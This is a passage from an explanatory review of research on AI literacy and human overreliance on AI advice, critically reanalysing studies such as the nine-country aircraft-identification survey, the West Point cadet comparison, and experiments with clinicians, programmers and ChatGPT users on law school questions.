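So far the error rate has been the same for every task. Suppose instead that a chatbot is wrong on 2 percent of routine tasks and 30 percent of unusual ones, and that an accountant gives it 90 routine tasks and 10 unusual ones. A check still takes 2 minutes, and an uncaught error still wastes 30 minutes.

On average, the chatbot will make 1.8 errors on the routine tasks and 3 on the unusual ones, or 4.8 in 100. The accountant could follow any of these policies:

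| Policy | Time spent checking | Uncaught errors | Time lost to errors | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 min | 4.8 | 144 min | 144 min |
| Check everything | 200 min | 0 | 0 min | 200 min |
| Check only unusual tasks | 20 min | 1.8 | 54 min | 74 min |

An accurate general warning that the chatbot is wrong 4.8 percent of the time would not help the accountant. That figure is below the 6.7 percent threshold, so under the rule they would check nothing. A stronger warning that raised their estimate to 10 percent would lead them to check everything. They would catch all the errors, but would spend 56 minutes more in total than if they had ignored the warning.

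Knowing where the errors fall cuts the total time to 74 minutes. Checking 10 tasks at random would catch about half an error on average, while checking the 10 unusual tasks would catch three. Users can resume checking where it is worthwhile only if they know how the tasks differ.

Experience is a poor way to acquire this knowledge because routine tasks are the ones people see most. Even someone who notices every error has a 36 percent chance of seeing none in 50 routine tasks. Their estimated error rate of 1.9 percent would then be almost exactly right for routine work but badly wrong for the first unusual task.

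AI literacy includes knowing that chatbots do worse on unusual tasks, but the accountant also needs to know enough accountancy to recognise one. For example, a client's pension from abroad may look like any other pension to someone who doesn't know that different tax rules apply.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that checking always finds the error. If a check finds only some errors, the threshold becomes

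cost of checking / (cost of an uncaught error × share of errors that a check finds)

If someone finds half of the errors they check for, the threshold doubles to 13.3 percent, and checking the unusual tasks is still worthwhile. If they find only a fifth, it rises to 33 percent, and checking is not worthwhile even on tasks where 30 percent of the answers are wrong. In Biswas's simulation, too, checks on harder tasks take more effort and are less likely to find an error. A novice may therefore be least able to check the AI on the tasks where it fails most, and would do better to ask an expert.

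### Knowing about a flaw and acting on it

In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

The November 2026 4TU.Ethics essay *I know very well, but all the same…* uses this story to argue that AI literacy won't protect people from chatbots. It accepts that people need to know that a chatbot is a mechanism, but argues that the problem often lies in what they want. The essay partly responds to Olivia Guest and colleagues, who promote "critical AI literacy". *Critical AI*, on Guest's website olivia.science, describes this literacy as the knowledge behind an expert-level critical perspective, such as the ability to tell hype from true scientific claims.

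The essay is about harmful attachment to chatbots, and Weizenbaum's secretary had not accepted a wrong answer, so her story is only indirect evidence about overreliance. But a similar gap between knowing and acting could easily arise at work. An analyst who knows that chatbots invent figures may still send a chatbot's figures off unchecked because a report is due and the analyst wants them to be right.

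A researcher could detect this gap by asking people how often they think the AI is wrong and then recording whether they check its output. If the analyst says 1 percent, better information might help. With the figures used above, an error rate of 10 percent is enough to justify checking, so if the analyst says 10 percent and still doesn't check, more information about error rates probably won't help.

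Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives the pessimistic view some support, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". A review cannot establish this, because other kinds of training might work even if those researchers had tried by 2010 did not. The review also predates modern chatbots.

People can still act on knowledge without recalling it each time if they have turned it into a habit. An analyst who always opens the source of every figure before sending a report doesn't need to doubt a figure to check it, even at the end of the day. Practice could also make checking quicker and better at finding errors, and both would make it worthwhile in more cases. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, but that doesn't rule this out, because a person can use a system for years without practising how to find its errors.

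A habit of checking everything would commit the accountant to the 200-minute policy, so a useful habit has to respond to some visible sign of risk, such as a citation or a foreign pension. Prompting people to think harder does not guarantee that they become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of *cognitive forcing*, which includes measures such as making people wait before they see an AI's explanation. In that study, cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on both wrong and right predictions.

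## Survey experiments on whether a little knowledge is worse than none

If a little knowledge raises people's confidence more than their skill, a short course on AI could leave them more likely to accept wrong output than if they had learned nothing. The largest study of this idea, a survey experiment in nine countries, found a pattern that seems to fit. However, the researchers measured how often people changed their answers after getting advice, not how often they accepted wrong advice.

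### From the beginner's bubble to a prediction about AI

Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning described the *beginner's bubble* in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), which covers six studies. In four of them, people learned an unfamiliar task from experience, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were only a rough guide. They were not overconfident at the start, but after a few cases they eagerly formed theories, often mistaken, about how to do the task, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Later cases cast doubt on those theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, then began to rise again.

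The other two studies found a similar pattern in how people of different ages rate their own financial literacy. Young adults rated theirs much higher than their knowledge justified. Self-ratings then stayed level until late adulthood, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily with age.

The bubble differs from the better-known Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who perform worst overestimate themselves most. The review article *The psychology of being a beginner* distinguishes "rank beginners", who know nothing yet, from "experienced beginners", who know a little. The bubble forms among experienced beginners.

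Horowitz and Kahn applied this idea to AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). They predicted that people with no background in AI would be averse to its advice, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserved.

The prediction needs a step that the original studies don't supply. Sanchez and Dunning measured people's confidence in their own judgement at a task. Someone who is too sure of their own judgement has less reason to take advice from a machine. Koch describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. Horowitz and Kahn also expected people who were more confident at their task to take less advice.

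A little knowledge would produce overreliance only if it made people overestimate *AI*. That could happen, but someone who has read two articles about chatbots inventing court cases might just as easily underestimate it.

### The nine-country aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment in 2022 with 9,016 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only adults in cities.

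Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they learned whether each answer was right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds per round, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

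In most of the real rounds, the person gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things about the recommendation:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the recommendation was right or wrong

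In about one round in nine, the person got no advice and could not change their answer.

The researchers then combined three measures into an AI background index running from 0 to 1. *Familiarity*, two-fifths of the index, covered whether people had heard or read about AI. *Experience*, another two-fifths, covered programming and the use of applications such as translation tools and search engines, including whether people recognised that these used AI. *Knowledge*, the last fifth, came from two quiz questions. In the version of the quiz that Kahn and colleagues later printed, people have to say which of several general statements about AI are true and identify the main types of machine learning, but neither question tests whether they know when an AI system is likely to be wrong.

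Horowitz and Kahn used a statistical model to predict how often people at each level of background would change their answer after advice from the AI, with characteristics such as education, age and practice accuracy held constant:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
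| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The values in all four rows rise and then fall, as hypothesized. The rise is largest for familiarity, which reflects exposure to AI as a topic more than understanding of it.

The differences are modest. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. That gap is about as large as the differences on the combined index, so skill at recognising aircraft mattered roughly as much as AI background.

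### Changing an answer is not the same as overreliance

The rates in the table combine right and wrong advice, so they can't show whether people discriminate between the two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, makes this discrimination central to its definition of appropriate reliance. For example, if half of the advice is right, a group that switches to right advice 40 percent of the time and to wrong advice 10 percent of the time has an overall rate of 25 percent. A group that switches 25 percent of the time whether the advice is right or wrong has the same overall rate but doesn't discriminate at all.

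This makes the labels in the hypothesis hard to justify. A 20 percent rate counts as aversion among people with no AI background, while a 16 percent rate counts as balance among people with the most. The rates alone do not show that people at the peak relied on the AI too much, that those with no background relied on it too little, or that those with the most relied on it the right amount.

The extra switching at the peak also did not necessarily do much harm. The nine experimental conditions were about equally common, so the advice was right about half the time. People got 53 percent of their practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing between two options. If they were as accurate in the real rounds, they were right in 53 percent of their disagreements with the AI, and the AI was right in 47 percent. A group that switched to the AI's answer in 5 more disagreements per 100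 rounds, with no ability to tell good advice from bad, would lose about 0.3 right answers. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time, the group would have gained about 4 right answers from the same 5 switches.

Many people also had no way to check the advice. Kahn and colleagues explain that one of the three identifying features was completely hidden in the harder rounds, so even a careful person could not always confirm the answer from the picture.

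One of Horowitz and Kahn's analyses comes closer to measuring judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, it measured the share of answer changes that went from wrong to right rather than right to wrong. That share rose from about 50 percent among those with little AI background to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. General suspicion would not produce this result, because it would reduce good and bad changes alike. This is the best evidence in the study that AI background helps people use advice well. However, it covers only people who had done badly during practice, and it leaves out correct advice that they ignored.

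Horowitz and Kahn fitted their curves to the rounds with AI advice, and it would be useful to compare these with the rounds in which a human analyst gave the advice. If the same rise and fall appeared there, the likely explanation would be that people with some AI background change their minds more readily in general, perhaps because they are more engaged with the survey. Finding the pattern only with AI advice would strengthen the case for an effect specific to AI.

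### How much evidence there is for the fall

The claim that a little knowledge is worse than a lot depends on the right-hand side of the curve, where few people scored. For the combined index, the model's formula is

change in log-odds of switching = 1.289 × index − 1.547 × index²

Log-odds are a way of expressing a probability that lets the model add effects together. The first term pushes switching up as background increases, and the squared term pulls it down, more and more strongly at higher scores. The curve peaks where the two balance:

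index at the peak = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42

Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. Starting from the reported 20 percent at an index of zero, the formula gives these rates:

| Index score | Position in the sample | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest score | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three-quarters of people score lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the fitted curve | 25% |
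| 0.86 | Highest score in the summary statistics | 19% |
| 1 | Top of the scale | 16% |

For at least three-quarters of the sample, then, more AI background went with slightly more switching, and the fitted curve falls only at higher scores. The reported 16 percent at the highest level matches the formula's prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the summary statistics, the prediction is about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background.

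The formula's squared term can produce only a smooth, symmetrical arch (in log-odds), so the best-fitting curve may turn down at the far end even if switching rises and then levels off. A more direct check would be to fit one straight line to the people below the peak and another to those above it, and see whether the second reliably slopes down.

The unadjusted averages give the hypothesis more support. When Horowitz and Kahn plotted the actual rate of switching against the index, without holding other characteristics constant, the rate peaked near the average score of 0.22, then declined and levelled out after about 0.31. The decline therefore starts among ordinary respondents and does not depend on a handful of experts, whereas the model puts the peak above 0.35. But the unadjusted averages also reflect differences between countries and levels of education, which the model was meant to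 remove.

The evidence is weakest for people with the highest knowledge scores, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions completely right. They received AI advice in about 44 percent of their ten rounds, which gives roughly 110 decisions, and each person's decisions are likely to resemble one another. The predicted fall to 16 percent among the most knowledgeable therefore comes largely from extending a curve fitted to people with lower scores.

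Horowitz and Kahn's results are reasonable evidence that, in 2022, people who had never encountered AI were a little less willing to act on its advice than people who had. The results are weak evidence that expertise reverses this effect, and they don't show that people with a little knowledge accepted more wrong advice than people with none.

### West Point cadets and civilians

The later study by Kahn and colleagues does distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

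The cadets had much more AI background than the full 2022 sample. About 14 percent of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3 percent of that sample. Kahn and colleagues therefore gave knowledge the same weight as familiarity and experience in a revised index.

To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people had enough visual information to check the answer:

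| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 702 | 236 |
| Average AI background index | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% (143 rounds) | 3.9% (20 rounds) |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% (718 rounds) | 44.4% (229 rounds) |

The last two rows are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which that kind of error was impossible. Overreliance was about twice as high when measured as the share of wrong advice accepted. Kahn and colleagues estimated this share at 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets, using a model that covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups.

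The cadets accepted less than half as much wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, which at first sight is the result that AI education should produce.

#### What the rejection figures include

The near-equal rejection rates may understate the difference between the groups. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, but they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, when no switch was possible. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45 percent of them. That makes about 1,580 rounds with advice, very close to the 1,592 in the table. If the analysis had covered only disagreements, there should have been roughly half as many.

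On this reading, a person who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer was counted as having rejected correct advice. That would explain the surprising result that both groups apparently rejected about nine in ten of the correct recommendations.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that people's first answers were as accurate as they were during practice. Of every 100 correct recommendations to civilians, 52 would have confirmed an answer that was already correct, and 48 could have corrected a mistake. Civilians would have rejected about 38 of those 48, or roughly 80 percent. For cadets, only 23 of every 100 could have corrected a mistake, and they would have rejected about 12 of those, or roughly half. The real figures could be quite different, because practice had no time limit. But the cadets may well have been better than the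 civilians at taking correct advice when they needed it.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence in that answer.

#### Whether AI knowledge explains the gap

The cadets made better use of advice, but the study provides little evidence that their knowledge of AI was the reason. When Kahn and colleagues modelled who followed wrong advice, the AI background index had an estimated effect of 0.069 with a standard error of 0.116. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.30, so the data are consistent with no effect or a small effect in either direction. Being a cadet still had a large effect (−0.937, with a standard error of 0.371) after the model controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex.

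This doesn't rule out an effect of AI knowledge. The model included AI background only as a linear effect, so if overreliance rose and then fell as background increased, the rise and fall could have cancelled out. The index also may not have measured the kind of knowledge that matters. West Point teaches all cadets about working with AI and using it responsibly, and lessons like these might change how people treat advice without helping them name types of machine learning.

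The cadets don't fit the 2022 curve neatly either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets are further along it, towards accurate calibration. That is consistent with a peak near 0.2, as in the unadjusted averages. But the fitted curve peaks at 0.42, and the cadets' average would be about 0.39 under the original weights. The fitted curve therefore implies that cadets should switch to AI advice about as often as the civilians, or slightly more, but they changed their answers in 14 percent of all rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for the civilians.

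Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, with no time limit and a guide to compare the aircraft against, so many of them were probably guessing. Someone who is guessing has no basis for rejecting wrong advice. In the model, practice accuracy did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. They are also a poor measure of effort. Future officers have a professional reason to take an aircraft identification task seriously, while a member of the public answering an online survey may just want to finish it.

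The two groups differed in other ways that a model can only partly adjust for. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57 percent of them were women, compared with 28 percent of the cadets. The cadets were also more likely to be studying science or engineering.

Among civilians, those who agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among cadets, slightly more disagreed than agreed. Yet cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it. Their wariness was therefore specific to AI's mistakes, which is closer to what AI literacy courses aim for than a general dislike of AI would be. The study can't show where this attitude came from.

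Finally, the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI background scores to greater exposure to AI over those three years. News about chatbot errors in that period could have made anyone more careful with AI advice. Testing a new group of civilians in 2025 would have removed this doubt.

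Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training made the difference. The comparison shows that a group of people can accept much less wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, but it doesn't establish that teaching people about AI will have this effect.

### The opposite curve

Haritz and colleagues, writing about how schools should teach machine learning, propose almost the reverse of Horowitz and Kahn's hypothesis. They agree that novices tend to reject AI, but they describe people with moderate AI literacy as the best calibrated and suggest that the heaviest users may rely on AI too much.

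| AI background | Horowitz and Kahn's hypothesis | Haritz and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| None or very little | Averse to AI | Averse to AI |
| Some | Relies on AI too much | Best calibrated |
| A great deal | Relies on AI about as much as it deserves | May rely on AI too much |

Both hypotheses can be drawn as an upside-down U, so they are easy to confuse. Horowitz and Kahn's curve shows reliance, so the middle is the riskiest place to be, whereas the curve in the account by Haritz and colleagues shows the quality of calibration, so the middle is the best place to be. A school that accepted the first hypothesis would therefore worry about stopping after an introductory course, while one that accepted the second would aim for the middle and worry about pupils who use AI constantly.

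Haritz and colleagues say their pattern is consistent across the research on trust, but they cite only one study, *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues, 2025). The study was an online survey of 400 adults recruited through academic and social channels. Participants rated their familiarity with AI on a five-point scale. They also rated their confidence in AI's ability to make simple decisions, make complex decisions and recall information, and said whether they would trust AI or a human more in situations such as medical diagnosis.

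The survey did not find the proposed curve. People who said they were more familiar with AI expressed more trust in it for all three types of task. The survey directly compared a high-familiarity group with a low-familiarity group, so that comparison could not show a peak or dip in the middle.

The idea about heavy users seems to come from Alruwaili and colleagues' comment on a chart that shows only how many people chose each level of familiarity. They write that the long experience of "power users" may "predispose them to greater reliance" on AI, and that novices' limited exposure probably makes them sceptical. These are reasonable guesses, but the survey didn't test them. Participants received no AI answers to accept or reject, and the paper lists the lack of real AI performance among its limitations. A person who trusts AI more because they have learned what it does well would give the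 same ratings as one who trusts it too much.

There is therefore even less evidence for the opposite curve than for Horowitz and Kahn's curve. Haritz and colleagues use the opposite curve to support a teaching method, and say that the method's effect on trust is still a theoretical prediction.

Both accounts could be partly right, because they concern different kinds of background. Haritz and colleagues suggest that heavy users over-rely on AI because they have had a lot of exposure to it without learning how it fails. A person needed to know some facts about AI, and probably to have programmed, to score near the top of Horowitz and Kahn's index. An office worker who has used a chatbot every day for two years might therefore rank near the top in Haritz and colleagues' study but only near the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's index.

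A study that could settle the matter would measure AI use and tested knowledge separately, record acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, and include enough people who rank high on each measure of experience. Finding enough of these people would be the hardest part. If each person made one decision, researchers would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 25 to 16 percent. If members of the public got full marks on the quiz at the same rate as the 2022 respondents, researchers would have to survey more than 110,000 of them to find 310 who did, so they would need to recruit experts deliberately.

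## Comparing more and less literate users on the same task

Several teams have measured people's AI literacy or familiarity with AI and then watched them prescribe drugs, read code, look up facts or answer law school questions with help from an AI. Their results seem to conflict. More literate people took less of the AI's advice than less literate people in some studies and about as much in others, and in one pair of studies they overestimated their own scores more.

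Some of the conflict arises because the teams measured different outcomes. Literacy could have different effects on following wrong advice, failing to check it, misjudging one's own score and wanting to use AI. All of the results are also associations, so age, enthusiasm or subject knowledge could explain any of them.

### Following the AI's advice

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest gap. The researchers asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, 12 of them with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who called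 themselves "extremely familiar".

This sevenfold difference does not show that unfamiliar clinicians accepted more bad advice, because, as in the 2022 aircraft survey, the figures combine right and wrong advice. Eight of the 12 recommendations were the drug that five experts rated best for the patient, and four were a drug they rated as a poor choice. The two percentages only limit what an average clinician in each group can have done:

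| | Not at all familiar | Extremely familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations matched (of 12) | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 4) | 0 to 4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 8) | 3.9 to 7.9 | 7.4 to 8 |

The clinicians unfamiliar with AI may have accepted all of the wrong recommendations or none of them. Those extremely familiar with it can't have accepted many, but they also rejected more than 90 percent of the correct ones.

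Rejecting so much advice kept the clinicians from scoring higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.357 on the cases without advice, while someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose (a correlation of −.19), even though confidence went up (.13). Wrong advice lowered the average score across all clinicians to 0.299, but Jacobs and colleagues did not report whether it harmed the unfamiliar ones more.

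The 5 percent figure is odd because someone picking at random from the 24 antidepressants that the experts rated would match the recommendation almost as often, about 4 percent of the time. Clinicians more familiar with AI also found the recommendations more helpful (.32), although they used them less. One possible explanation is that some respondents ticked high numbers on every scale and chose drugs carelessly, since Jacobs and colleagues recruited people through social media and gave each of them a $20 gift card. This is speculation, but the cases without advice could be used to check it, because careless respondents would do badly on those too, while clinicians who merely distrusted the model would not.

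Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, counted right and wrong advice separately. The 432 students, all on computing courses at the University of Florida, first rated their own understanding of AI systems and their limitations. They then saw 14 short Python programs and were asked what each would output. Each program came with a chatbot's recommendation and reasoning. Eight of the recommendations were right and six were deliberately wrong.

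The students followed 97.6 percent of the right recommendations and 86.0 percent of the wrong ones, so their discrimination was only 11.6 points. They made the correct choice, accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, in 61.8 percent of their decisions. A student who accepted everything would have been correct in 57.1 percent.

Self-rated AI literacy had almost no correlation with this last measure (.03), and with this many students a true correlation above about .12 is unlikely. Because the students hardly ever rejected correct advice, the measure mostly reflects how much wrong advice they followed. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that feeling knowledgeable about AI does not protect people from its errors. Self-rated programming knowledge did not help either (−.04), even though students could check each recommendation by working through a few lines of code.

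Pitts and colleagues put more weight on another result. Among students who trusted the chatbot less, higher literacy was associated with better reliance, though the effect was small. For students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, each additional standard deviation of literacy predicted an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of appropriate decisions, or roughly a quarter of a problem out of 14. For students whose trust was one standard deviation above average, literacy predicted almost no difference.

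The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the students rated their trust after the task. Catching errors may have lowered their trust in the chatbot, rather than low trust helping literate students catch errors.

### Blaming the model or the missing context

A user who catches an error still has to decide what it implies about the system. Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, studied this with programmers. For example, a programmer might ask GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to remove incomplete rows from a table. Copilot has access to the programmer's code but not the data file, so it guesses the column names. If it guesses "Industry" and the file has no such column, the code fails.

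The programmer can blame the model or the missing file for the faulty code. Psychologists call the tendency to blame the actor and overlook the circumstances *correspondence bias*. The plan for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* predicts that AI literacy weakens this bias. People who know little about AI may not realise that the missing file matters, and they may have expected perfection. They will conclude that Copilot is bad at coding and ignore its next suggestion, even a good one. More literate people should reject the faulty code but use the assistant again when it has the information it needs.

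This prediction concerns whether users learn where errors occur. A programmer who blames the model for an error learns only to be suspicious, while one who realizes the assistant hadn't seen the file can paste in the column names next time, or check only code that refers to data the assistant hasn't seen.

However, the two explanations overlap more than the theory suggests. In the plan, the missing file fully explains the error, but a better assistant might have asked for the column names or warned that it was guessing. A programmer who blames the model for not disclosing its uncertainty is therefore partly right.

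The planned experiment had three tasks. In each, people would write some code, see Copilot's version, revise their own and then learn how many tests both had passed. Copilot's code would be good in the first and third tasks, but in the second task one group would get code with invented column names. The plan measures how far people adopted the advice like this:

weight of advice = change from first code to final code / difference between first code and Copilot's code

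A value of 0 means the person changed nothing, and 1 normally means they adopted the advice completely. If Copilot's version differed from theirs by 40 characters and they changed 10, the value would be 0.25. But the formula counts a change in any direction. If someone saw Copilot's faulty code, realised that their own was wrong too and fixed it in a different way, they would appear to have taken the advice. The plan also includes an analysis of whether the final code worked, which partly addresses this problem.

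Leffrang and colleagues found that AI-literate people took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". This suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad, though they also used less of the good advice. The abstract does not give the size of either effect, so it does not show how selective they were. Using 20 points less bad advice and 2 points less good advice would be a clear success, while reductions of 20 and 18 points would be close to blanket suspicion.

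The abstract also doesn't mention the predicted return to following good advice in the third task. That return is the main test of the attribution theory, since literate people could reject bad code simply because they program better or distrust AI. The plan does include statistical controls for programming skill and distrust, which would help rule out those explanations.

The table above shows that the sevenfold difference among clinicians could occur even if the unfamiliar clinicians did not over-rely on AI. The plan, however, cites this difference as a sign that less literate people over-rely on AI.

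### Choosing to verify

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people looked for outside evidence, which neither the students nor the programmers had to do. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with four possible answers and a chatbot's suggestion already on the screen. Each person saw three correct suggestions and three wrong ones. There was a web search button beside the chatbot, and a browser extension logged which pages people visited.

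The participants varied widely in how much they checked. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference to how often they checked. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages.

Yazan and colleagues measured chatbot literacy by asking people to rate their own familiarity with seven items related to AI and chatbots. This rating did not reliably predict checking of any kind. For ordinary web pages, the estimated effect was positive but very imprecise (0.58, standard error 0.46), so the study can't rule out that more literate people check considerably more.

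The results for the answers themselves are more puzzling. Converting the published models into probabilities for a typical question, with the other measures at their average or baseline values, gives:

| | Average literacy | One standard deviation higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrong: person agrees with it | 35% | 32% | .37 |
| Chatbot wrong: person picks the right answer | 15% | 21% | .01 |
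| Chatbot right: person agrees with it | 75% | 72% | .40 |

When the chatbot was wrong, more literate people were more likely to answer correctly, but not clearly less likely to agree with it. This is possible because someone who rejects the chatbot's answer still has three others to choose from and can easily pick another wrong one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literacy affects how well people evaluate what they find rather than how often they look.

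That may be true, but the estimate for agreement is too uncertain to rule out an effect of literacy. For users one standard deviation above average literacy, the plausible rate of agreeing with a wrong answer ranges from about 25 to 40 percent.

The statistical models may also understate the effect of literacy because they control for people's trust in chatbots and how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. If a literate person rejects an answer because they know chatbots often get questions about conflicting records wrong, the rejection would be counted as an effect of perceived difficulty rather than literacy. A model without these two controls would better estimate the total difference between more and less literate people.

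Surprisingly, people who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages to check answers were no more accurate, probably because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. French Guiana has more than any country, but it is a French territory, so the expected answer at the time was Suriname. A careful person could search, find French Guiana at the top of a list and wrongly conclude that the chatbot was right.

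People who consulted other AI tools more often scored higher overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Their higher scores may therefore come from other traits these people share rather than from consulting several AIs.

Participants probably checked more than the public would. Most people who started the survey left after learning that they had to install the extension, and the search button was a constant reminder to participants that they could check.

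### Judging one's own work

People can also accept an AI's answer and then misjudge how good the result is. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to solve 20 of the law school questions mentioned earlier and then estimate how many they had got right. In their first study, they compared ChatGPT users with an earlier sample who had worked alone and averaged 9.45. In the second, they recruited their own comparison group and promised extra money for accurate estimates.

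| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score (of 20) | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised scores by about three and a half points in both studies, and its users overestimated their results by nearly four points. People without AI overestimated theirs by just as much, so the second study doesn't show that ChatGPT made people more overconfident. ChatGPT raised their estimates by about as much as it raised their scores.

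The users' overestimate may have come partly from overrating ChatGPT. Afterwards, participants in the first study guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but the version they used, GPT-4o, averaged 13.65. With a newer model that solved 19, an estimate of 17 would be too low.

Fernandes and colleagues then correlated these results with the three parts of SNAIL, the literacy questionnaire. An asterisk marks correlations that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real link:

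| | Technical understanding | Critical appraisal | Practical application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate, Study 1 | .21* | .10 | .05 |
| Overestimate, Study 2 | .20* | .14* | .09 |
| Actual score, Study 1 | −.06 | .06 | .06 |
| Actual score, Study 2 | −.04 | .08 | .12 |
| Telling own right answers from wrong, Study 1 | −.10 | .03 | .05 |
| Telling own right answers from wrong, Study 2 | −.21* | −.12 | −.15* |

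The second study did repeat the main literacy result. People who rated their technical understanding more highly overestimated their scores more, with almost the same correlation as in the first study. The effect is modest. In the first study, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated technical understanding overestimated their scores by about 0.8 questions more. Higher ratings on critical appraisal, the part of the questionnaire closest to catching errors, did not go with less overestimation either.

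The last two rows concern people's confidence in individual answers. People rated their confidence after every question, and Fernandes and colleagues calculated how often a person's right answers had higher ratings than their wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and ChatGPT users averaged 0.62 in both studies. In the second study, people with higher self-rated technical understanding did worse on this measure. That result was not reliable in the first study, so it is less certain than the result about overestimation.

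People can overestimate their scores without accepting more wrong answers. Suppose two people copy ChatGPT's answer to every question and both score 14, but one guesses 14 and the other guesses 18. They accepted the same wrong answers, so they overrelied equally, but only the second overestimated their score. Actual scores were not reliably related to any part of the questionnaire, so there is no sign that people who felt more literate accepted more errors. Scores can't settle whether they did, though, because someone who accepted more wrong answers and more right ones could end up with the same total.

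Overestimation could still lead to overreliance later. Someone who thinks they and ChatGPT got 17 out of 20 has less reason to check the next answer than someone who knows they got 13. Participants in these studies could have done much more checking. In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues removed about three-quarters of the 11,944 prompts from their analysis of how people used the chatbot, because those prompts appeared to be copies of the questions. They classified 59 percent of participants as relying heavily on the answers without questioning them.

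The second study's comparison group did not fill in SNAIL, so we can't tell whether people who rate their AI literacy higher also tend to overestimate themselves when they work alone. We would expect them to if general self-confidence explained the link between self-rated literacy and overestimation.

### Wanting to use AI

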